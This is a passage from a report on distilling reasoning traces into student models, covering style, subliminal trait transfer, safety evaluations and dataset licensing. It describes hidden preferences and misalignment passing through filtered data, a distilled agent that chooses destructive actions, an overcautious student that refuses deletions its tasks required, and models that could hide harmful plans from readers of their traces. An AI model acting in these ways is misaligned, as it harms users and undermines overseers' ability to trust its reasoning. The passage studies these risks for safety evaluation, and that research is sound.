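| All digits randomised | 5.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 81.8 | 23.3 | 56.1 |
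| All steps deleted | 79.2 | 13.3 | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced | 77.0 | 10.0 | 44.5 |

The researchers conclude that structure is critical and that the content of individual steps has minimal impact. The evidence for the first claim is strong. A student trained on shuffled traces did no better than before training, although it wrote longer responses with more reasoning keywords than the student trained on the correct order. It had learned the wording without the reasoning, and over 92% of its responses began with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

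The second claim goes too far. Unaltered traces raised the average by 9.6 points, and wrong answers removed 3.2 points, a third of that gain. The digit results also have a statistical explanation. When 70% of the digits are random, a position still holds the correct digit with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, while each wrong digit appears with probability 0.07. A student that learns these frequencies and picks the most probable digit will often still calculate correctly. When every digit is random, all ten have a probability of 0.1, so the student can't learn which one is correct. This would explain the sudden fall from 62.0 to 2.7. The student may have kept calculating correctly until then because the correct digits were still the most common, not because numbers are unimportant.

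Shuffling the steps also affects content in a way, since a step that uses an earlier result no longer follows from anything. The experiment shows that it is essential for each step to follow from the ones before it.

Correct traces and correct answers are similarly weakly related on other tasks. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) trained models to answer questions about a given text, using examples that paired correct answers with either correct or incorrect traces. Correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of the test problems, and incorrect traces did not consistently lower accuracy.

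### Whether habits predict later gains from RL

A habit may also be valuable because it helps a model improve more during later RL. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, investigated why RL improves some models much more than others. They gave Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B the same RL training on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similar, low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

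The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to look for four habits in the responses:

- verification, or checking a result
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that fails
- subgoal setting, or dividing the problem into smaller ones
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before RL. Its scores then rose as verification and backtracking became more frequent.

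To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers fine-tuned Llama before RL on solutions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed them. Llama improved about as much as Qwen when the examples included backtracking. Examples with the same habits but wrong answers worked equally well. Llama stayed at about 30–35% when the examples had empty traces or traces filled with placeholder tokens to the same length, so extra length alone did not help.

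When the examples contained all four habits, RL strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two. Late in its own training, Qwen stopped stating its checks and tried one combination after another until it found the right one. A program that counts phrases like "let's verify" would record this as a loss of verification, even though the model was still testing its answers.

The experiment tested only two small models on one puzzle, which consists largely of trying combinations and checking them. But the effect doesn't depend on practising the puzzle, because Llama also caught up with Qwen after further pre-training on mathematical web pages selected for these habits. If the finding holds more widely, a developer who plans to run RL after distillation should examine the student's habits as well as its score, because two students with equal scores could improve by very different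 amounts.

### Long traces and short traces

The placeholder test suggests that trace length has little value in itself. In *Learning to Reason*, Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues (2025) compared R1 and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as teachers. They kept 242,000 mathematics problems that both models had solved. R1's responses averaged about 15,500 tokens and those of gpt-oss about 3,500.

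The researchers then trained two 12B base models, one from the French company Mistral and one from the chip maker NVIDIA, on each set. The scores are pass@8, in percent:

| Student and benchmark | Score, gpt-oss traces | Score, R1 traces | Tokens, gpt-oss traces | Tokens, R1 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo, AIME 2025 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12,951 | 29,328 |
| Mistral-Nemo, GSM8K | 96.4 | 97.2 | 609 | 3,883 |
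| Mistral-Nemo, MATH-500 | 88.8 | 88.0 | 3,456 | 14,293 |
| Nemotron-Nano, AIME 2025 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 7,980 | 20,179 |
| Nemotron-Nano, GSM8K | 97.0 | 97.7 | 375 | 2,010 |
| Nemotron-Nano, MATH-500 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 1,350 | 5,931 |

The students inherited the length of their teachers' reasoning traces, but their scores were similar. The largest gap, on AIME 2025, is two questions. NVIDIA's model had already been trained on R1 traces, and its loss on them was low from the start. It still learned the shorter style without a clear drop in its scores, which suggests that later training can replace the trace length a model learned earlier.

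Pass@8 may hide a difference in reliability between the students. The evaluation also stopped responses at 32,768 tokens. Mistral-Nemo averaged 29,328 tokens per response on AIME after training on R1's traces, so the limit must have cut off many of its attempts.

Each training run covered about 11.5 billion tokens, which is roughly 14 passes through the gpt-oss traces but only three through the R1 traces. The comparison therefore shows the results of using the same amount of training compute on each set, but it doesn't show that a model learns as much from one short trace as from one long one.

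### Copying the actions without the reasoning

In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained students on agentic tasks and left the teacher's reasoning out of the training data. The students learned to reproduce a teacher's actions after an empty reasoning block. A second loss, computed on text each student had written itself, limited how far it drifted from its original behaviour.

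The researchers then turned thinking mode back on. The students still reasoned in their own style but acted more like the teacher. With Qwen3.6-27B as the teacher, Qwen3-4B's success rate on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, rose from 7% to 18%, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 12% to 25%. Adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning after the empty block raised the 4B student's rate to 35%.

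The method also works when a company hides its model's traces. Using only the visible outputs and reasoning summaries from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the researchers raised Qwen3-4B's score to 48% on AppWorld and from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software.

A student can therefore gain ability without adopting the teacher's style of reasoning. An agent that looks up an order before changing it is checking its work, even if it doesn't write "let me check". A finished mathematical solution usually leaves such checks out, which may explain the seemingly conflicting result of Li, Cao and colleagues, whose student got worse when they deleted all the reasoning steps.

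The students also started with different abilities. Qwen3-4B could already reason at length, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had to learn this from the traces. The actions evidently didn't contain all the useful information, since brief summaries nearly doubled the 4B student's success rate.

### Whether style carries ability

Researchers disagree about whether inherited style is mostly a surface feature or the means by which distillation improves reasoning.

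Experiments in which style and ability change independently support the surface view. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on traces from Moonshot's Kimi K3 to predict the products of chemical reactions. Before training, Qwen3-8B used backtracking phrases in every trace, while only 11% of Kimi K3's traces contained any. SFT lowered the student's share to 13% but raised its accuracy from 1.2% to 31.0%. When the researchers asked the trained student to consider alternatives, it used 2.4 times as many backtracking phrases but was no more accurate.

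The traces may not reflect how Kimi K3 normally reasons, because it could see the correct product while writing them and was told to be concise. The student's accuracy fell by 3.7 points when the researchers told it that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. After two rounds of training on its own outputs, the drop grew to 9.2 points. The experiment doesn't show whether more backtracking in the traces would have made the drop smaller.

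The surface view also explains why the students of R1 and gpt-oss did about equally well, why removing words like "wait" did limited damage, and why the CoT-Proxy students could keep their own style. It is harder to reconcile with Gandhi and colleagues' finding that wrong solutions with the right habits prepared Llama for RL as well as correct ones did.

That finding is central to the case for style as the mechanism. *Style over Substance* (Lippmann and Yang, 2025) further supports that case. Students trained on synthetic traces that copied the stylistic patterns of reasoning models did about as well as students trained on real traces, even when some of the synthetic traces led to wrong answers.

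The reverse test also works to some extent. In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) altered the writing style of a teacher, a 12B Google model, by changing its internal activations as it wrote. They mixed rambling notes, irrelevant digressions, false starts and heavy jargon. The teacher's accuracy barely changed, but its students' accuracy fell by about 6–12% on two mathematics benchmarks. Digressions alone reduced one student's GSM8K accuracy by up to 32%, although the teacher was most accurate in that style. When another model rewrote the traces in plain language, students could easily learn from them again.

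Adding digressions and false starts to a trace changes its structure and length as well as its wording, so this isn't a clean test of style. For most students, false starts did the most harm on MATH-500. Backtracking that a developer adds artificially evidently can't replace backtracking that solves a problem.

Style can also matter because some text is easier for a student to learn. *TraceForge* describes training one 9B Qwen student on 5,000 coding-agent examples from Anthropic's Fable 5, and another on the same answers with new traces written by a Qwen model. The student trained on the Qwen-written traces scored 3.7 points higher on the coding benchmark HumanEval+ and 7.1 points higher on MBPP+. The 3.7-point difference is weak evidence because each version had only one training run, and the HumanEval+ score with Fable 5's own traces fell from 66.5% to 33.5% during training before recovering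 to 64.6%.

*The Quality-Utility Paradox* similarly reports that training small models on a stronger model's polished answers could make them worse at mathematics than training them on their own. Both results fit the earlier evidence that students learn best from text close to their own style, and they don't support copying the teacher's style for its own sake.

Much of the disagreement comes from using "style" for both wording and structure. Wording is mostly a surface feature, as the shuffled traces show. Structure can help the student solve problems that require searching for a solution, as in Countdown or competition mathematics. It probably helps less when the main obstacle is missing knowledge, which may be why reconsidering did nothing for the chemistry student. Frequent use of "Wait" in a student's output is therefore weak evidence of what the student can do.

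### Similarity between different developers' models

Shared teachers can also make models from different developers resemble one another. DeepSeek trained Qwen and Llama students on the same dataset, and NVIDIA also used R1's traces. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely 18 models from eight providers resembled Claude Sonnet 4.5 on simulated customer service tasks.

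Some similarity is unavoidable, since every model has to call the cancellation tool to cancel a flight. The researchers therefore distinguished tools that every successful model used from optional ones, such as an extra lookup before the cancellation. Their tool-use score combines similarity in the choice of optional tools, the order of actions, and the reuse of earlier results. A language model also rated similarity in wording and response patterns from 1 to 5.

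Moonshot's Kimi-K2, in thinking mode, was the closest to Claude Sonnet 4.5 of the models from outside Anthropic, scoring 82.7% on tool use and 3.65 on wording. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 83.0% and 3.85, while GPT-5 scored 76.1% and 2.70. Kimi-K2 matched Sonnet 4.5 on optional tools slightly more often than Opus 4.1 did. It also shared Claude's habit of using exclamations like "Perfect!".

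To check that the tool-use score responds to distillation, the researchers fine-tuned a 14B Qwen model on 200 of Claude's task records. The model's similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to R1, which was not its teacher, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. Distillation can therefore leave detectable signs of a particular teacher in a student's actions.

The reverse inference, that one model learned from another because they behave alike, is much weaker. Both may have learned from a third model or trained on similar tasks or web pages. The scores also depend on the sample of tasks. Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 83.0% in the main comparison but 87.2% in a separate sample of 50 tasks. That 4.2-point difference is larger than Kimi-K2's lead over the next model, GLM-4.6, at 80.3%.

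Similarity between models matters when developers use one to check another. Two models that each miss 10% of errors will both miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but could both miss as many as 10% if they have inherited the same blind spots. Yang and colleagues raise this concern, but their results don't show that similar habits lead to the same mistakes. On tasks that both models in a pair failed, Kimi-K2's agreement on optional tools was slightly higher with GPT-5 (0.387) than with Claude (0.355).

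## Checking for inherited safety flaws and hidden traits

A reader can find a student model's reasoning habits in its traces, but the student can also inherit a preference or safety flaw that is not mentioned anywhere in its training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In one experiment, they instructed a model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A student trained only on those lists also developed a preference for owls.

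### How a preference passes through unrelated data

The replication by van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, follows the original design:

1. The researchers give a chat model a system prompt such as "You love owls." This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues short number sequences, adding up to ten numbers each time, until it has produced 30,000 completions.
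3. A program discards completions that are badly formatted or refer to the trait, and the researchers keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on these completions without the system prompt.
5. They train a control student in the same way on numbers from the model without the system prompt.
6. They ask both students neutral questions, such as what their favourite animal is.

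The replication confirmed the effect for animals in Qwen2.5-7B and found a stronger one for politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, the student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. A classifier could barely tell a biased teacher's number sequences from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 where 0.5 is chance.

The original study also found the effect in code and reasoning traces, and found that it can transmit misalignment, a tendency to give harmful or hostile answers. A developer who removes every harmful sentence from a trace dataset could therefore still pass on a teacher's misalignment. But the strength of the effect varies a lot. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a weaker effect in Google's Gemma3-4B and almost none in Mistral's Ministral-8B.

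### Why shared weights matter

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the shared starting point of teacher and student. A simplified calculation shows the idea. Suppose the teacher's weights equal the student's plus a small change d, which contains the preference. For any input, the two models' outputs then differ by about Jd, where J describes how the outputs respond to each weight. If training reduces the squared difference, one small step changes the student's weights by an amount proportional to JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and d is:

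d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

The step therefore never points away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. The argument fails if the student starts from unrelated weights, because its outputs then differ from the teacher's for many other reasons.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) found a more concrete mechanism. The researchers measured the average shift that the system prompt caused in the teacher's activations. Fine-tuning produced a similar shift in the student. Removing the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect. The same concept corresponds to different activations in different models, which would explain why the numbers have little effect on an unrelated student.

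Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the two models need to share. They used two families of small research models, Pythia and OLMo, and compared each student with controls:

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
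| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer can therefore occur without a shared base model, but it is usually weak. The last column also omits all runs that failed to beat the controls.

Skills can transfer in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen student got better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. A Nemotron student, built on a different base model, scored 9.5%, about the same as its control (9.3%).

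### Which real models meet the condition

Several of DeepSeek's own models share a base model with their teachers. R1 learned from the traces of Dev2, which also came from V3-Base, and the specialists that taught V3.2 and V4 had the same base as their students. Qwen's flagships also share a base with their teachers, since they trained on their own traces when Qwen added the non-thinking mode. R1's six Qwen and Llama students have a different base from R1, and the smaller Qwen3 models also differ from their teachers, which were of different sizes. We don't know whether V3 shares a base with its teacher, because DeepSeek hasn't disclosed the base of its internal R1.

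Hidden transfer is plausible when the condition is met, but that doesn't show that any took place. A student that doesn't meet the condition may still be unsafe, because any model can learn what a text expresses. Preferences have passed between model families through ordinary prose after filtering, but *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that such prose keeps subtle traces of the preference, which human readers can often identify.

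On-policy distillation, which DeepSeek used for V4, does not protect students from inheriting the teacher's traits. In Tang and colleagues' work, students wrote all the training continuations themselves but still picked up the teacher's preferences through its probabilities. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested a filter in this setting, using a judge model to remove misaligned student responses before each update, which discarded 15–20% of the samples. After training, the Llama student's misalignment rate was 39.6% with the filter and 39.3% without it. The filter made equally little difference for the Qwen and OLMo students.

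### Whether the effect would survive in full-scale training

Most of these experiments use a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which leaves the original weights W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

The rank r limits how many directions the update can take, and α sets its scale. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-1 adapter trains 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

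Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning depends on LoRA. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it was fragile in other ways. For example, one student model chose the wolf in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in 12.9% with an empty system prompt.

Feng and colleagues agree that adapters strengthen the effect but do not agree that it is an artifact. In their experiments with 25,800 examples, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Penalties that kept the weights close to their starting values also strengthened transfer, as did adding new examples. Full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more data than a rank-2 adapter to transfer the preference. Tang and colleagues also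 observed transfer under full fine-tuning, in a 160-million-parameter model.

The failures with 10,000 to 26,000 examples therefore give little reassurance to a developer with 800,000. Nobody knows how number sequences compare with reasoning traces at that scale, so the risk to a large successor model remains uncertain.

### Unsafe actions that survive filtering

A preference for owls is harmless, but *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tested a dangerous one. The researchers trained a Llama teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it produce 400 plans for 60 safe tasks, such as writing reports. They discarded every plan that contained a word like "delete" or "wipe" and trained a copy of the original Llama model on the rest.

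On ambiguous tasks, such as handling an account with unusual login activity, the student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Some of this increase came from the teacher's terse style, which taught the student to act at once. A control student, whose teacher had learned reversible actions in the same style, chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials. When the agents could investigate first and their actions took effect, 33.9% of the student's episodes ended with something destroyed, compared with 11.2% of the control's.

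Adding a language model as a second filter removed only one of 1,200 plans and did not reduce the transfer. The first filter may have contributed to the transfer. It removed between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans, so the mix of tasks that remained could reflect the teacher's bias.

A Qwen student of the Llama teacher acted destructively in an average of 25.5% of trials across three training runs, compared with 16.2% before training. The individual runs gave 35.4%, 3.6% and 37.4%, so this is weak evidence that destructive behavior transfers between model families. The runs with a Llama student also varied widely, from 8.8% to 59.8%.

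### How safe R1 is without its filter

Some of a teacher's safety flaws are easy to measure. *DeepSeek-R1* documents a test with 1,120 risky questions, half in Chinese and half in English, covering discrimination, crime, harm to people and ethics. GPT-4o judged the responses. DeepSeek then combined the questions with jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into ignoring its safety training. These are the percentages of unsafe responses:

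| Model | Direct questions, no filter | Direct questions, filter | Jailbreaks, no filter | Jailbreaks, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 17.6 | 5.3 | 36.4 | 2.3 |
| R1 | 25.2 | 8.5 | 85.9 | 4.3 |

The filter is a separate system on DeepSeek's own service. It compares the user's message with a list of keywords, sends suspicious conversations to V3, and uses V3's assessment to decide whether to retract the response. Downloaded copies of R1 don't include the filter, and neither do student models trained on R1's outputs.

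V3 and R1 share a base model, so their later training must account for the difference, but DeepSeek did not test which part of that training caused it. By contrast, *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) reports that R1 refused 67.6% of risky questions, which it puts 7.77% above V3, and gave no harmful responses. Both results could hold if R1 handles plain questions in Chinese well but does worse under pressure or in other areas.

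For distillation, the most worrying figure is R1's score on HarmBench, a public safety test where higher is safer. Without the filter, R1 scored 58.0 when judged on its answers alone and 35.0 when judged on its traces as well. V3 scored 67.0. R1 lost many points on copyright, for example by writing out song lyrics, so the scores exaggerate the physical danger. Still, R1's traces evidently contain unsafe material that its answers leave out, and a student model trains on both.

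### What the distilled students inherited

DeepSeek's six students missed most of R1's safety training. During R1's last round of RL, DeepSeek used a safety reward model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The students had no RL, and the reasoning traces they were trained on came from a checkpoint before that round. Five of the six also started from models without general instruction training, so they had little safety training to begin with.

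*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested how the students respond to risky questions in Chinese. The 32B student was generally the best at refusing and gave the fewest harmful replies. The 70B student did best on responsible guidance, and the 1.5B student did worst on both that and harmlessness. Safety didn't consistently improve with size, and a developer can't infer one student's behaviour from another's.

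Political censorship needs its own test because DeepSeek's in-house questions have no category for it, although the filter's instructions require responses to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". A downloaded copy of R1 runs without the filter but keeps the restrictions it learned in training, and its text can pass them on to models trained on it. The mathematics and code that make up most of DeepSeek's dataset are unlikely to carry these restrictions, but the general examples, which include factual questions, are more likely to.

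Refusal rates alone are not enough to check for inherited safety flaws. The Chinese evaluation includes questions about "value violations", and the 32B student refused these most often. If some of these questions are politically sensitive, a high refusal rate could reflect censorship as well as caution.

An obvious fix is to add safety traces, in which a model reasons its way to a careful answer or a refusal. An experiment by Dang and colleagues suggests that this could work but could also make the student too cautious. They trained a student on plans from a teacher that preferred reversible actions. The student then chose a reversible action in 82.7% of trials, compared with 1.0% for the original model. But the tasks required deletion, such as removing an account that belonged to a verified botnet, so the cautious choice was wrong. Developers who add safety traces should therefore also measure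 unnecessary refusals. They should test jailbreaks separately, since a student that refuses plain requests may still comply with disguised ones.

### Reading a student's trace as evidence of its intentions

Developers read traces partly to find out whether a model intends something harmful. This works only if the trace is faithful, meaning it reflects what led to the answer. A correct answer with plausible reasoning doesn't prove the trace is faithful. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) cites experiments in which hints influenced the answers of ordinary and reasoning models, but the models didn't mention the hints in their traces.

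Distillation gives a further reason to doubt that a trace shows how the student reached its answer. RL makes a trace more likely when it ends in a correct answer, whereas SFT trains a student to reproduce the text. A student could learn to write "Wait, 6 and 12 are on both lists" when it would have answered 20 anyway. People and V3 had also rewritten some of R1's early training text, so that text was not a record of how a model reached an answer. DeepSeek designed its thinking text to begin with the user's needs, so a student's trace that opens with concern for the user may show only that the student learned the format.

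There is good evidence that a distilled model's reasoning trace affects its answer. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) compared models' answers before and after reasoning. Distilled reasoning models changed their initial answer in 65% of cases, often correcting a mistake, compared with 25% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for full reasoning models. The trace may still omit other influences on the answer, such as an inherited preference.

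Teachers may also be more faithful than ordinary chat models. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that an earlier study found this for R1, QwQ-32B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. That study used only one type of hint on one multiple-choice benchmark, and tested the teachers but not their students.

Training a successor on readable traces is a good start because it gives the model reasoning that people can check, but later RL can make that reasoning less readable. R1-Zero, whose RL rewarded correct answers and little else, mixed languages in its reasoning. Mixed languages reappeared during R1's second round of RL, especially when the prompts were in several languages, so DeepSeek kept its reward for consistent language.

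Readable traces can also mislead. DeepSeek's safety reward covered both the trace and the answer, while its helpfulness reward covered only the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning. Penalising harmful text in a trace may make the model safer, but it could also teach the model to carry out a harmful plan without writing it down. After such training, a harmless trace is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

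### Tests to run before release

Each of these tests requires comparing the student with its starting model, and preferably also with a control student trained on similar text from an unbiased teacher. Because results vary so much between training runs, the developer should test the exact model it plans to release.

- Ask risky questions with and without jailbreak prompts, with any external filter off, and score the traces and the answers separately.
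- Ask harmless questions that sound risky, to count unnecessary refusals.
- Ask political questions in several languages, and record refusals and one-sided answers separately from other safety results.
- Look for hidden preferences with direct questions and with everyday requests such as "Tell me a short story", since Feng and colleagues found that direct questions can miss most of the transfer. Repeat this under the system prompt used in training and under others.
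- Include traits related to any known flaw in the teacher, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related traits transfer in clusters. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) offers a way to detect a trait without knowing it in advance, but has tested it only on Qwen2.5-7B with rank-8 adapters.
- Give the student ambiguous tasks in a sandbox where its actions take effect, along with tasks that require a destructive action and tasks that forbid one.
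- Add a misleading hint to a question, and check whether the answer changes and whether the trace mentions the hint.
- Validate every automatic trace monitor on the student itself. In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a reliability flag that marked 56.3% of an ordinary model's traces on grade-school problems marked only 1.3% of those from DeepSeek's 7B student.

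## Checking the origin and licence of a trace dataset

A student can pass every safety test and still come from data its developer had no right to use. The licence on a dataset's page rarely settles this, because a trace dataset combines work from several parties. Some people wrote the problems, a company built the teacher, and others filtered and published the results. An audit can follow the order in which they made the data:

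1. Where did the problems come from, and who holds the rights to them?
2. Which model wrote the traces, and did the compiler run it locally or use a company's service?
3. What licence or terms governed the use of that model's text?
4. Who filtered the traces, and with the help of which other models?
5. What licence did the compiler attach, and is it consistent with the first four answers?
6. What does the licence of the student's base model add?

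### A worked example: s1K

The 1,000 traces of s1K make a good example because Muennighoff and colleagues documented nearly every step.

The problems came from 16 sources. The largest, NuminaMath, collects mathematics problems from websites. Others include past AIME papers, standardised tests such as the SAT, Stanford's PhD qualifying exams in statistics, and 23 brain-teasers from a website. An auditor has to examine the final selection as well as the original pool. AIME, GPQA and MATH supplied 22% of the questions in the pool, but the researchers took 384 of the final 1,000 directly from these three before sampling the rest.

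The rights to such problems are often unclear. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) holds the copyright in the AIME problems, yet researchers list very different licences for the AIME sets they use:

- Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, list Apache-2.0.
- *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) lists MIT.
- *Word Salad Chopper* (2025) lists MIT for the data file only and notes the MAA's copyright in the problems.
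- *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) and *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) report that the dataset cards give no licence.

Some of these papers may have used different copies of the problems. But someone who uploads a copy can't license text that belongs to the MAA. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* handles the gap well, since it doesn't infer a licence from the fact that the data is public.

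The researchers generated the s1K traces with Gemini Flash Thinking through Google's API, so Google's terms applied. In 2025, those terms barred customers from using the service to develop models that compete with it. It is debatable whether a university's research model competes with Gemini, but a company that collected the same traces for a commercial model would have a weaker defence.

Other models helped filter the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged which questions the two Qwen models had solved and sorted the questions by subject. Claude's text does not appear in the traces, but its judgements affected which questions were kept. An auditor should therefore list the judges as well as the teacher, because the judges' providers may also restrict how customers use the output.

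*Word Salad Chopper* lists s1K under Apache-2.0 and states that its artifacts include no proprietary or restricted data. That statement is hard to reconcile with the Gemini traces in s1K. The Apache licence covers whatever rights the dataset's compilers hold, but it doesn't release them from their agreement with Google.

The last and easiest step of the audit is to check the licence of the student's base model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Kou and colleagues list as Apache-2.0. A developer who distributes a modified version must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark changed files.

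A week after releasing s1, the researchers used R1 to generate new traces for the same 1,000 questions and called the result s1K-1.1. The new traces replaced the Gemini text, and the student model trained on them scored 50.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 26.7% for the original. The rights to the problems remain unclear, and Gemini and Claude still influenced which questions are in the set.

### What the teacher's developer allows

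The check is simplest when the person who compiled the dataset ran an open-weight teacher model locally. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify, redistribute and sell the model if they keep the copyright notice and licence text. The licence does not mention training, but DeepSeek's release page for R1 explicitly permits distillation to train other language models.

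The Apache-2.0 licence on QwQ-32B is also permissive. It adds a patent licence and does not restrict how people use the model's outputs. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the same licence, so traces from that model come under different terms from traces that customers obtain through OpenAI's API.

Using a model through an API means accepting the provider's terms, even when the model's weights are open. A dataset card that names R1 as the teacher is therefore incomplete unless it also states whose servers ran the model. Hugging Face generated the traces for OpenR1-Math-220k by running R1 on its own cluster of 512 GPUs. The cluster produced 180,000 traces a day, according to *Open R1*.

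The main American providers restrict training on their closed models. Their terms in 2025 included these rules:

| Provider | Restriction in 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Customers may not use output to develop models that compete with OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Customers may not use the service to build competing products, including by training competing models. The usage policy also bars training an AI model on prompts and outputs without Anthropic's permission |
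| Google (Gemini API) | Customers may not use the service to develop models that compete with it, or try to extract or replicate parts of it |

Companies often revise these documents, so an auditor should save both the current version and the one in force when the compiler generated the traces. The auditor should also check which agreement applied, since consumer and business accounts can have different terms.

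Anthropic's usage policy can require permission to train on Claude's traces even when its rule on competition doesn't apply. For example, a hospital would need permission to train a small model on those traces to sort its own mail, even though it would not be competing with Anthropic.

### The main open datasets

The teacher is usually easy to identify, but the problems and filters can bring in other companies' text. In OpenThoughts, for example, R1 wrote the traces for the 114,000-example version, and QwQ-32B wrote those for the 1.2-million-example version. But Guha and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wherever they needed a language model to generate questions, so an auditor who looks only at the traces would miss the OpenAI text.

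Some of the dataset's best science questions came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and from organic chemistry textbooks. Stack Exchange publishes its users' posts under a Creative Commons share-alike licence, which requires anyone who shares an adapted version to use the same licence. Textbooks normally remain under full copyright. A plain Apache-2.0 label doesn't show either restriction.

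Origins become harder to trace when one dataset absorbs others, as AM-DeepSeek-R1-Distilled did. Zhao, Wang and colleagues generated about 900,000 of its responses with R1 and took the other 500,000 entries from existing datasets, including OpenThoughts, Bespoke-Stratos, s1K and the full s1 pool (*1.4 Million Open-Source Distilled Reasoning Dataset to Empower Large Language Model Training*, 2025). They kept existing responses that passed their checks, so some Gemini traces may have entered the set. They label the origin of each response, so an auditor can separate the R1 responses they generated, marked "am-0309", from the rest.

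Zhao and colleagues allow only research use of their dataset, although R1's licence permits commercial use. They also warn that its sources overlap and that the recorded origins may contain errors. A developer training a student model for commercial use could instead generate new R1 traces for problems they clearly have the right to use.

Derived datasets often lose their licence information. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* uses a filtered mathematics subset of OpenThoughts whose dataset card gives no licence. The paper reports both the missing licence and the original dataset's Apache-2.0 licence, which is more useful to readers than reporting only one.

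### Public traces from closed models

People have also published traces from closed models. Glint Research's *Fable 5 traces* (2026) contains 4,665 examples of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 working as a coding agent, from 60 sessions. Of these, 3,712 came from local logs and 953 from elsewhere, mostly other uploads. Glint Research recommends the set for SFT and distillation research. It labels the set AGPL-3.0, a software licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified version, or lets others use one over a network, to share its source under the same terms.

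The card includes a warning for commercial users to check whether AGPL-3.0 is compatible with their work, but no mention of Anthropic's terms, which are the more obvious obstacle. The examples also contain terminal output, file paths and code from the sessions, so other people may hold rights in parts of the text, and some of it may be private.

*TraceForge* took its Fable 5 examples from a different set, TeichAI's Fable 5 Cursor Traces. The paper credits the contributor but gives no licence and doesn't explain how that person collected the traces. It treats the reasoning as Fable 5's real traces, although it says that some leading companies return only an answer or a short summary. An auditor would need the original session logs to find out whether the text is full reasoning or a summary.

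*TraceForge* argues that its method doesn't violate any provider's agreement, because the model that writes its replacement traces was trained only on Qwen text. But one student model was trained on Fable 5's answers along with the Qwen-written traces, so the argument covers only part of the pipeline.

The paper also proposes a version for cautious developers, in which a Qwen model rewrites the answers too, and says this removes the legal exposure. But the replacement trace is still written to reach Fable 5's answer, so Fable 5 influences the data even if none of its words remain. Whether a provider's terms cover this use depends on their wording, and the paper cites no legal authority for its view.

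These are the main sets and the questions that remain about each:

| Dataset | Teacher | Size | Stated licence | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
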